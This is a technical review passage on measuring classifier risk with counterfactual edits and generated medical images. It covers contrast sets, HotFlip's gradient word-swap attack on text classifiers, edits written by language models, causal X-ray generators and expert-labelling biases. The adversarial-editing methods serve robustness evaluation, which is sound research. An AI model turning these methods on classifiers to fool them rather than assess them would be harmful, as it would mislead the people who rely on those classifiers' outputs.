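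A model could also score lower on edited inputs because they are harder or have worse labels. To check this, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original inputs and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, compared with 9.6 and 4.6 for the models. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the human score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder or noisier edits may explain almost half of the model's drop there.

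For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, 1,000 edits take 17 to 50 hours, or about a week's work for one person. Grammar edits took 15 minutes each, and editing a medical record so that the correct diagnosis changes would presumably also take longer.

Contrast sets can reveal some of a classifier's errors near a pivot but cannot rule out others, because experts write only a few of the possible edits, and only the kinds they think of. A classifier can get a perfect score and still use a shortcut that nobody on the team suspected.

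### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik and colleagues had already collected human edits on a larger scale, mainly to use as training data. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Other workers rewrote sentence pairs from SNLI. Each revision cost $0.65, and revising a review took about five minutes. The team inspected every revised review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three further workers checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data.

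A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on original reviews but 51% on revised ones, which is about as good as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But on sentence pairs, even a BERT model trained on 500,000 examples fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when workers had rewritten the premise.

The editors often disagreed about what to change. Two editors revised each review, and the team measured their overlap by dividing the number of word positions both changed by the number either changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, and ranged from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. Two groups of editors who start from the same pivots will therefore produce different test sets, which makes any risk figure based on one group's edits less certain.

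### Word swaps guided by gradients

People are slow and expensive, so many assessors have a program write the edits. A widely used method comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. It needs access to the classifier's internal numbers, because it uses the gradient of the loss J, which estimates how J responds to small changes in the input. If a program swaps word a at position i for word b, the estimated change in the loss is

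∂J/∂x(i, b) − ∂J/∂x(i, a)

where x(i, b) is the input number that is 1 if word b stands at position i and 0 otherwise. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the sentence and compute the gradient.
2. Use the formula to score every possible swap at every position.
3. Keep the few best swaps, apply each one, and repeat the first two steps on the resulting sentences.
4. Stop when the classifier's answer changes or the number of swaps reaches a limit.

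A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single-word swaps. HotFlip uses the gradient to rank all of them after one forward and one backward pass through the network, while testing each swap directly would take about 600,000 runs of the classifier. The ranking is an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes and swapping a word is a large change.

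Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to swap single letters, which rarely changes a text's meaning, but swapping words often does. If "good" becomes "bad" in a movie review, the classifier ought to change its answer. To keep the correct label the same, the researchers required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and similar in meaning by a standard numerical measure, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, they could fool the classifier by changing one or two words in only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one, "terrific" replaced "good" in a scathing review that called *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse movie.

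SparCAssist uses the same gradient to push the classifier towards the other class, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such rules about meaning. Instead, a separate program called ExPred marks the words that seem to determine the sentiment, and SparCAssist swaps only those unless the user picks others. This keeps the number of edits manageable, but it doesn't test whether the classifier relies on the other words.

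### Filling in blanks

A masked language model predicts missing words. To edit a sentence with one, a program blanks out a word, takes the model's most likely replacements (often the top 50) and looks for one that changes the classifier's answer. SparCAssist also offers this method. It adds a statement after the blanked sentence that the review has the opposite sentiment, which makes the model more likely to predict words of that sentiment.

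A word can fit the blank without preserving the meaning, as "superb" and "dreadful" both fit "The film was ___". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, whether single-word swaps by four programs preserved the meaning of the surrounding text. The two programs that use masked models averaged 2.55 and 1.85. TextFooler, which chooses words with similar numerical representations, scored highest but averaged only 3.47.

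Hauser and colleagues estimate from these ratings that 96% to 99% of the edits that fooled BERT did not preserve the meaning. Their standard is demanding because every swapped word in an edit must have an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's single swaps passed, so about 6% of its two-word edits would pass if swaps are independent.

Automated edits preserve a text's correct class more often than its exact meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews edited by nine programs. Participants chose the original class for 71.9% of the edited reviews and 88.8% of the unedited ones. The rate was lowest for BAE and CLARE, which both use masked language models, at 55.4%, not far above guessing. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the rate for unedited reviews.

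All of these edits had changed the classifier's answer. An assessor who assumed they all preserved the label would count some correct answers as errors and overstate the risk.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed a stricter check, in which judges explicitly rate whether an edit preserves the meaning, and only edits that average at least 4 on a 5-point scale pass. Edits written by people also need such a check. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers swapped words while watching a classifier's answers. Their edits read no more naturally than those of the best programs and preserved the sentiment no better.

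### Edits written by language models

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite whole sentences. The classifier under test labels each rewrite. If the label is not the intended class, the language model tries again with feedback, such as its own written critique. The process stops at the first success.

When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the changed inputs and received written critiques as feedback, this method changed BERT's answer for 99.6% of movie reviews and 90.0% of news articles, but only 56.6% of SNLI sentence pairs when it could edit just the premise. A single attempt with a simple prompt changed the answer for 92.4% of the reviews, 41.6% of the articles and 40.2% of the sentence pairs.

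Wang and colleagues call these edits "valid" because they changed the tested classifier's answer, but the correct class may have stayed the same. Their user study does not show whether it did, because its three participants rated edits of ten news articles for qualities such as feasibility and did not label the edited articles.

A retraining experiment in the same paper provides indirect evidence. The team trained classifiers on edits by a smaller language model and tested them on human-written edits. For movie reviews, the best versions raised accuracy from 50% to about 90%, almost as much as training on human edits did. For sentence pairs with a rewritten premise, human edits raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, while the language model's edits did not raise it. This may be because many of the model's edits to sentence pairs changed the classifier's answer but not the correct class.

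Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested this more directly by having 90 people label edits from five language models, each used with two prompting methods. The share of edits that changed the correct class ranged from 62% to 87% for news articles and from 42% to 73% for movie reviews. Each figure is based on 45 edits, so the margin of error is often more than ten points. When language models replaced people as judges, even the best judge's figures were off by almost 23 points on average.

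For SNLI, the participants found that every edit had changed the correct class. Yet in the *iFlip* experiments, edits made by simple prompting changed BERT's answer on only 31% to 53% of SNLI pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different language models and prompts, but it suggests that BERT often kept its answer when it should have changed it. The iterative method treats such cases as failed edits and rewrites them, although an assessor would want to record them as classifier errors.

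Language models can also write label-preserving edits to test for a suspected shortcut. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high for pairs containing the word "never", so a classifier could use that word as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove features like this while keeping the relation between the two sentences the same. A short program checked that the feature was gone, and another company's language model checked that the label had not changed. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. People who audited 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept their label.

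If removing a feature lowers the classifier's probability for the associated class, the classifier was probably using that feature. By this test, BERT used nine of ten suspected features, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, used six. One of the ten features raised the odds of its associated class about tenfold in the training data, but neither model used it, so a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier has learned the shortcut. The test covers only features that a short program can detect. Removing one feature can also change others, so the drop in probability may overstate how much the classifier relied on that feature.

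If the classifier is itself a language model, an assessor might ask it to write edits to an input that would change its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined such edits on an income-prediction task. Of the edits that had failed to change Llama 3.3 70B's answer, 91.4% still failed under all 50 variations of the prompt, so inconsistent answers do not explain the failures. The assessor therefore has to run the model on each edit to check whether the decision changes.

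### Edits that nobody would write

Hauser and colleagues argue that word-swap programs succeed mainly by feeding the classifier poor data. A classifier's answer to an absurd input matters little if the classifier will never receive one in use, and an expert's answer may not mean much either. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 60.3% of the edited reviews as computer-altered. The researchers point out that implausible text is a weak threat even when it comes from an attacker, because a phishing email in garbled English is unlikely to fool its reader.

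Careful human editing also leaves traces. BERT learned to tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues ask users of SparCAssist to rate how plausible and meaningful each edit is, but they leave these ratings out of their risk score, so an absurd edit that a user has rated counts as much as a natural one. Perplexity, a common automatic check, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It can flag clumsy wording, but a fluent sentence may still have the wrong label.

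In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal test for counterfactual inputs in tabular data. They were concerned about isolated pockets where a classifier's answer changes without support from any training example. They call a counterfactual input justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same predicted class without crossing the classifier's boundary. A program approximates this path with a chain of points, each less than a distance ε from the next and all with the same predicted class.

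To look for pockets around a pivot, the program takes these steps:

1. Find the nearest training example that the classifier correctly assigns to another class, and draw a sphere around the pivot that just reaches it.
2. Fill the sphere with random points and run the classifier on them.
3. Take the points that receive the other class, and link any two that are closer than ε, so that they form clusters.
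4. Mark the cluster containing the training example as justified.
5. For the other clusters, widen the search to the next nearest training example of that class, and continue until each cluster connects to an example or stops growing.

Any cluster that never connects is unjustified. Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had such a cluster nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. On average, these clusters made up 0.05% of the nearby counterfactual inputs for a dataset of iris flowers, but 26.6% for one about criminal reoffending. Laugel and colleagues then took the pivots with the most unjustified inputs around them and tried three methods of generating counterfactual inputs for each. Two of the methods produced justified inputs only 63% of the time on the iris data, but all three did so at least 84% of the time on the housing and reoffending data.

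An input can pass this test and still be unrealistic. Logistic regression has a single straight boundary, so every input on one side connects to the training examples on that side, however far it is from any real case. An assessor also may not want to avoid unjustified inputs. Laugel and colleagues wanted to keep them out of explanations, but a region where a loan classifier refuses people for no reason found in the data is a real risk if an applicant could fall in it.

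Like Scher and Trügler's robustness estimate, the test works only for inputs with few features. For text, people have to judge whether each edit is plausible, and they should do so before anyone sees the classifier's answers. Otherwise an assessor could excuse the classifier's failures by calling the edits implausible.

### What flip-only sampling measures

Even if every edit is plausible and reliably labeled, the risk figure depends on which edits the assessor counts. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 valid edits of movie reviews, and the experts and the classifier agreed on all the originals. The experts change their label on 300 of the edits. The classifier changes its answer on 250, including 200 of those 300.

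| | Classifier changes | Classifier does not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts change | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Experts do not change | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The experts and the classifier disagree on 150 of the 1,000 edits, or 15%. An assessor who looks only at edits that flip the classifier gets 50/250, or 20%, and misses the 100 cases where the classifier should have changed its answer but didn't. Using only label-changing edits, which make up most contrast sets, gives 100/300, or 33%. Using only label-preserving edits gives 50/700, or 7%.

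The 15% corresponds to the volume ratio that SparCAssist defines as local risk, and the 20% corresponds to what its flip-only sampling measures. Collecting more flips or hiring more experts would not eliminate this difference.

Flip-only sampling can even make the worse of two classifiers look safer. Suppose a second classifier changes its answer on only 100 of the same edits, and the experts agree with 95 of those changes. Its flip-only figure is 5%, compared with 20% for the first classifier. But it misses 205 of the 300 label changes, so it disagrees with the experts on 210 edits, or 21%, compared with 15% for the first classifier.

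An assessor can correct for this by also showing experts a random sample of the edits that did not flip the classifier and weighting each group by its size. For the first classifier, the disagreement rate across all the edits the assessor's method produces is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 13.3% = 15%. This rate estimates the volume ratio only if those edits are an even sample of the inputs near the pivot, and edits from experts, gradients or language models are not evenly spread.

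## Counterfactual images from causal and generative models

An assessor who wants to turn a chest X-ray of a woman into one showing the same patient as a man needs a generator, a program that learns from many real images how to produce new ones. Sex affects the ribcage, lungs and soft tissue all over the image, so nobody can make this change by hand the way an editor can change one word of a movie review and leave the rest alone.

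### Changing one fact about a patient

A causal generator estimates how a particular patient's image would have looked if one fact had been different. It needs a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and a function for each variable. For the image, the function is

image = f(causes, noise)

The causes are recorded facts such as sex, age and disease. The noise is everything about the image that those facts do not explain, such as the shape of this patient's ribs. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built such functions from neural networks. Their method makes a counterfactual image in three steps:

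1. Abduction: infer the noise from the patient's real image and recorded facts.
2. Action: set one fact, such as sex, to a new value, and update any other fact that depends on it.
3. Prediction: run the function again with the new facts and the old noise.

Suppose the heart is 12 cm wide in the average woman's X-ray and 13 cm in the average man's, and one woman's heart is 14 cm wide. Abduction infers a noise term of +2 cm for her, so the male version of her X-ray has a heart 15 cm wide. A generator that simply produced a man's X-ray would lose her enlarged heart, because the hearts it drew would be 13 cm wide on average.

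In the simplest version of the method, the generator adds a difference to the original image:

new image = original image + [μ(new facts) − μ(old facts)]

Here μ is the image the network predicts for this patient, given the facts. Since the original image stays in the sum, its fine details survive even if the network's images are blurry.

The causal graph is an assumption, and it affects the counterfactual. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) assumes that age causes pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Under that graph, making a patient older can also give them the disease. Without the arrow from age to disease, the same change would not affect the disease.

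### Risk across versions of one patient

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) use causal generators to measure how much a classifier depends on facts they think should not matter, such as sex and age. For each patient, they generate versions of the X-ray with different sexes and ages but the same disease status. The classifier gives each version a probability of disease, p. The loss is −ln p if the patient has the disease and −ln(1 − p) if not.

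Take a patient who has the disease. The classifier's output is 0.9 for the observed image and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for three altered versions. Counting the observed image as one of four equally weighted versions gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation for each patient, then averaged over all patients | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | loss of the mean prediction | 0.51 |
| Interventional expected risk | mean of the losses | 0.61 |
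| Tail risk, level α | mean loss over the worst share α of versions | 1.06 (α = 0.5) |
| Worst-case risk | largest loss | 1.20 |
| Flip rate | share of versions on the other side of the decision threshold from the observed image | 50% (threshold 0.5) |

The mean prediction is 0.6, which gives a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The separate losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.92 and 1.20, which average 0.61. An ordinary test would use only the observed image and record a loss of 0.11.

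In symbols, with N patients, labels yᵢ and a distribution q over the altered facts a, the first two measures are

marginal risk = (1/N) Σ loss(E[pᵢ(a)], yᵢ)

interventional expected risk = (1/N) Σ E[loss(pᵢ(a), yᵢ)]

where E is the average over q. The tail risk replaces this average with the CVaR at level α. The flip rate is (1/N) Σ P(version a of patient i gets a different decision from the observed image), with a drawn from q.

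Marginal risk never exceeds interventional expected risk, because the curve −ln p gets steeper as p falls. Lowering one prediction therefore adds more to the loss than raising another by the same amount removes. For example, predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51, but their separate losses average 0.65. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it applies to healthy patients too, with 1 − p in place of p. The two risks are equal only if the classifier gives all versions of each patient the same probability.

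Interventional expected risk is usually the better summary, because a hospital runs the classifier on one image and does not average its predictions over counterfactual versions of the patient. In the example, the mean prediction of 0.6 is above the threshold, which hides that the classifier misses the disease in half of the versions.

The four risk measures use the original disease label as the reference standard, which is valid only if the generator preserves the disease. The flip rate uses the classifier's prediction on the observed image instead, so it needs no labels but doesn't account for whether that prediction was correct.

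### A test on deliberately biased classifiers

To test whether these measures detect bias, Ibrahim and colleagues built classifiers with known biases. The classifiers had to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays from two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The researchers made 16 versions of each test image, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, and gave each version equal weight.

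Starting from an ordinary classifier, they introduced three kinds of bias, each at three strengths:

- They added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the classifier's log-odds of disease for female patients. An addition of 2 turns a probability of 50% into 88%.
- They removed 80%, 90% or 95% of diseased men and healthy women from the training data, so that being female predicted disease.
- They removed training examples in a way that made old age predict disease, again at three strengths.

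Each kind of bias increases in strength over three steps, starting from the ordinary classifier, so there are nine steps in all. A good measure should rise at every step. The table shows the number of steps at which each measure rose, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary risk | Marginal risk | Interventional expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 6.33 | 8.33 | 8.66 |
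| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 7.00 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 6.66 | 8.00 | 8.33 |

The ordinary risk is the average loss on the unaltered test images. On CheXpert, it was 0.444 for the ordinary classifier and 0.443 for the one with 1 added to women's log-odds, so it did not reveal the bias. The interventional expected risk, however, rose from 0.594 to 0.771.

Any rise, however small, counts in a measure's favor. Most of the increase came with the first step, from no training bias to some. Among the three classifiers with age bias, for example, the interventional expected risk was 0.750, 0.754 and 0.758. With only three seeds, such small differences could be noise, so the results are stronger evidence that the measure detects bias than that it can rank biased classifiers.

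The tail and worst-case results contain errors. For one classifier on CheXpert, the average loss over the worst tenth of versions (the tail risk) is 1.991, but the worst-case risk is only 1.390, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Because the loss is never negative, the average over the worst half of versions can be at most twice the average over all versions, but for two classifiers on MIMIC-CXR it is more than twice (1.215 against 0.583, and 1.232 against 0.581). At least one number in each pair must be wrong, so the MIMIC-CXR averages over all versions may be wrong too.

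Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that generated images give more precise estimates for rare groups. If a test set of 5,000 patients includes 100 from a rare group, an ordinary estimate of the classifier's average output for that group uses only those 100 patients' images. A generator can produce an image of each of the 5,000 patients as a member of the group, which reduces the random error. But if the generator depicts the group inaccurately, the estimate will be biased, and generating more images will not remove the bias.

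### Letting the generator find what matters

Ibrahim and colleagues' method tests only the variables an assessor has chosen. In an audit of skin cancer classifiers, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used generative models to find image changes that would alter a classifier's output, and dermatologists then described what had changed. The details here come from the May 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared that December.

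The team audited five classifiers: two from academic research, two from smartphone apps, and a smaller reconstruction of a competition winner. They tested each on ordinary photographs and on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type, without a causal graph. Each generator was trained to produce realistic images that received a chosen score from its classifier and could be turned back into roughly the original.

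The audit then ran as follows:

1. From each real image, the generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version, named after the classifier's answers.
2. The team discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible defects. This left 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images that had usable pairs for all five classifiers.
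3. The same dermatologists independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma, without knowing which classifier the pair came from or which image was which.
4. They described every difference they noticed. After the first 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a list, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

Twenty pairs took about half an hour. At that rate, the 960 pairs would take each dermatologist 24 hours.

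Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually moved the classifier's prediction towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, when the team tested it on dermoscopic images.

All five classifiers also responded to features outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots and the texture of the surrounding skin. In the photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which consistently shifted predictions towards melanoma. This difference was most prominent for the competition classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the audit cannot show which one the classifiers responded to.

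Making an image pinker pushed some classifiers towards predicting melanoma and others towards predicting benign. The team checked this finding without a generator, because ordinary software can change an image's colour and nothing else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images, and the classifiers' scores moved in the directions expected from the audit. For DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, the largest shift in the average score was a fall of 0.17. No comparable software exists for most of the other features, so the findings about them lack this kind of confirmation.

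Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a generated pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate on real images. An assessor who ranked the classifiers by this agreement would therefore have chosen a less accurate one.

The audit did not produce a risk figure. The number of pairs in which a feature differed depends on the feature's effect on the classifier, but also on how common the feature is, how easily the generator can change it and how easily a dermatologist can see it. The audit is most useful for finding candidate shortcuts, which an assessor can then test one by one.

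### Changes that nobody asked for

If a generator changes more than requested, an assessor may blame the classifier for a change the generator made. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, measured how often generators make these extra changes. Many generators have a setting called guidance that makes the requested change more visible, but it strengthens the effect of every attribute the generator is given, including those that should stay the same. For example, when the team requested a change in breast density on a mammogram, strong guidance also added circular skin markers.

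Xia and colleagues used separate classifiers for sex, race and disease to check whether changing one attribute of a chest X-ray exaggerates others. If an attribute becomes easier to recognise after a change to a different attribute, the generator has exaggerated it. After a change of sex, the recognition score (AUROC) for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 9.0, 5.7 and 10.7 points with three existing methods. It rose by 0.6 points with their own method, which sets the guidance separately for each group of attributes. Exaggerating the disease would make the task easier for the classifier being tested, so its measured risk would be too low.

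Researchers commonly check a generator in three ways, which *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives from the properties of an ideal one:

- Composition: setting a fact to the value it already has should return the original image.
- Reversibility: changing a fact and then changing it back should also return the original image.
- Effectiveness: after a change of sex, the image should look like one of the new sex to an independent judge, which may be another classifier or a program written by a person.

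These checks have to be read together. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless generator that always returned the original image would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Effectiveness depends on the judge, so if the judge recognises sex by a shortcut, a generator can pass by changing only that shortcut.

Even a generator that passes all three can give the wrong counterfactual. In the heart example, suppose widths are spread symmetrically around the average for each sex. One model changes a woman whose heart is 2 cm wider than the average for women into a man whose heart is 2 cm wider than the average for men. Another changes her into a man whose heart is 2 cm narrower than the average for men. Both changes are reversible, and both models fit the data equally well because no person is observed as both sexes.

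For a single measurement, assuming that people keep their rank rules out the second model. Rank is harder to define for an image with thousands of pixels. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) work out conditions under which the data and the assumptions determine a single answer. They conclude that earlier image generators, including some of their own, do not meet this standard and cannot support causal claims.

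In Ibrahim and colleagues' results on CheXpert, the ordinary classifier had an interventional expected risk of 0.594, compared with an ordinary risk of 0.444, although nobody had deliberately biased it. The difference could come from a real dependence on age and sex, from flaws in the generated images, or from both. An assessor can get some idea of the generator's share by regenerating each image with the patient's own sex and age and running the classifier on the result. Any change in the loss is then due to the generator. This control would not reveal side effects that occur only when the sex or age changes. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using their measures alongside generator validation and tests on outside data.

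### Comparison with real shifted data

A more direct check is to predict how a classifier will perform on a new kind of data and then test that prediction on real examples. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-rays and mammograms in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, or from one sex, and used a causal generator to convert the test images to the other manufacturer or sex. They compared the change in performance on the converted images with the change on real images of that kind, after matching the real images for age group and the share of patients with pneumonia. In the mammography experiment, the classifiers graded breast density, and the shift was to images from three other scanner models.

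For comparison, they ran simple stress tests that changed the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the original images. The table shows the correlations between predicted and real changes in performance.

| Shift | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple test | Direction correct, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
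| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammography | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

This is good evidence that generated images can predict the effect of a known shift, but the correlations overstate how well the images can compare classifiers. The scanner experiment pooled two shifts, one to Philips scanners, where performance fell, and one in the other direction, where it rose. A test that correctly predicted only whether performance would fall or rise would therefore show a high correlation.

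Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In this experiment it was 0.49. If the test had separated the two groups of nine classifiers perfectly but ordered those within each group at random, τ would be about 0.53. The result is therefore little evidence that the test could identify which classifier in a group of nine would lose the most performance on images from a new scanner. τ was higher, at 0.70, for the shift between sexes.

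The predicted size of a change was also sometimes wrong. On one mammography scanner, the Senograph 2000D, the generated images underestimated the fall in performance, with an average error of 0.031 in AUROC. The simple tests had only slightly larger errors, from 0.033 to 0.040.

Stammel and colleagues also trained their generator on images from the target scanners. They did not need disease labels for these images, which is useful because a hospital with a new scanner usually has images long before it has enough labelled cases. But the method cannot predict performance on a scanner that has not yet produced any images.

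In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image generator to chest X-rays using relatively little data. On three datasets, the adapted generator produced sounder counterfactuals than existing methods. The team also used its images to detect a classifier's shortcuts and reduce the classifier's reliance on them.

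### When age is evidence

Even with a perfect generator, researchers would still have to decide whether a classifier should ignore age. Ibrahim and colleagues call age a nuisance variable, but older patients may be more likely to have the disease. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a text-driven generator with no causal graph changed the signs of pleural effusion when the prompt changed only the age. The generator presumably learned this link from its training data, but the link does not establish that age causes the disease.

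Suppose 20% of a hospital's older patients and 5% of its younger ones have an effusion, and an X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as likely with an effusion as without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an effusion is 50% for an older patient and 17% for a younger one. If the hospital follows up every patient whose probability is above 30%, a classifier that uses age correctly will change its decision when the patient's age group changes, and this will count as a fault in the flip rate.

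The risk measures also penalise a classifier for using age. Every patient, sick or healthy, appears at the same eight ages in the generated images, so age carries no information about disease there. Using age can only worsen the classifier's results on these images, even if it makes the classifier more accurate at the hospital.

Whether the classifier should use age depends on how doctors use its output. If a radiologist combines the output with what she knows about the patient, she will count age twice if the classifier has already used it. If the output is the final estimate of the patient's risk, leaving out age makes the estimate worse. The same problem came up in the dermatology audit with brown spots on the surrounding skin. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, but they may indicate age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor.

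An assessor should therefore decide which variables are legitimate evidence before running the test, and report the results for sex, age and scanner separately. For a legitimate variable, the assessor should compare the change in the classifier's estimate with the change that real data support. In the example above, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 17% when the patient becomes younger, and a fall to 2% would be as much of an error as no fall.

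## Collecting expert judgements

The way an assessor collects expert judgements on the edited inputs can change the risk figure a good deal, even if the classifier stays the same.

### Who counts as an expert

Any fluent reader can label a movie review, but medical images are harder to label. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three general ophthalmologists and three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The specialists then discussed every image they had disagreed about until they reached a consensus, which became the reference standard. The ophthalmologists' majority vote found 83.8% of the cases that were moderate or worse by this standard, and the specialists' majority vote from before the discussion found 88.1%. The specialists probably did better partly because they had set the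 standard themselves.

What the experts can see also matters. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, a 2026 study of software that reads retinal scans, graders worked at three levels of information: the current scan alone, the current and earlier scans, and those scans plus the medical records. Experts who see only the current scan can judge whether the software read it properly, and having the records brings them closer to judging whether it was right about the patient.

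*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review, compares two evaluations of one commercial family of dental AI tools. Sensitivity was 92.3% when an expert and a trainee set the reference using the same X-rays as the software, and 47.9% when two specialists set it using three-dimensional CT scans. The evaluations also differed in size, design and patients, and the first covered only 60 teeth, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reference standard. But if experts see only the flat image, they will miss whatever it doesn't show, and the software's failure to find it will not count as an error. Generated images have no CT scan against which to check the experts' judgements.

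### What to ask

The assessor can ask for a label ("Is this review positive or negative?"), for a rating of the classifier's answer ("How well does 'negative' match what you expected?"), or for a direction of change ("If this patient were older, would survival be less likely?").

Labels are the most reusable judgements, because the same labels can score later classifiers. A rating of a prediction applies to one classifier's answer, so the assessor has to collect new ratings for every new model. SparCAssist's 1-to-5 ratings of the prediction let experts express doubt, but experts can also do so without seeing a prediction, by rating the review itself on a scale from clearly negative to clearly positive.

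The form should also have separate boxes for "implausible" and "cannot judge", because an example can be one without the other. "The film were superb" is clumsy but obviously positive, while a blurred photograph of a real mole may be plausible and still impossible to classify. In SparCAssist, Zhang and colleagues describe no option for an edit that makes sense but has no clear class. An annotator would presumably rate the classifier's prediction 3, and that rating would count towards the risk score.

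Krause and colleagues started with 1,958 photographs and excluded the 145 (7%) that were not fully gradable. This is reasonable if the clinic would retake a bad photograph. If the classifier will have to answer anyway, excluding these inputs leaves some of the risk unmeasured. Suppose experts can judge 180 of 200 inputs and disagree with the classifier on 18 of them. The disagreement rate is 10% on those 180, but it could be from 9% to 19% on all 200, depending on how the classifier did on the other 20. An assessor can report that range.

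### Whether experts see the classifier's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Experts who rate a classifier's prediction can't avoid this, because they have to read the prediction first. Anchoring makes them agree with the classifier more often, so the classifier looks safer. For example, experts who don't see the predictions might disagree with the classifier on 200 of 1,000 inputs. If seeing the predictions would lead them to agree on 80 of those 200, the measured disagreement falls from 20% to 12%.

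Nobody has measured this in SparCAssist, but there is plenty of evidence from similar tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations, many of them about vaccines. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could.

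Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade the same GPT-4 labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions did not save the workers time, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may have slowed them down.

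Experts do somewhat better than these crowd workers, whose task was deliberately ambiguous. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

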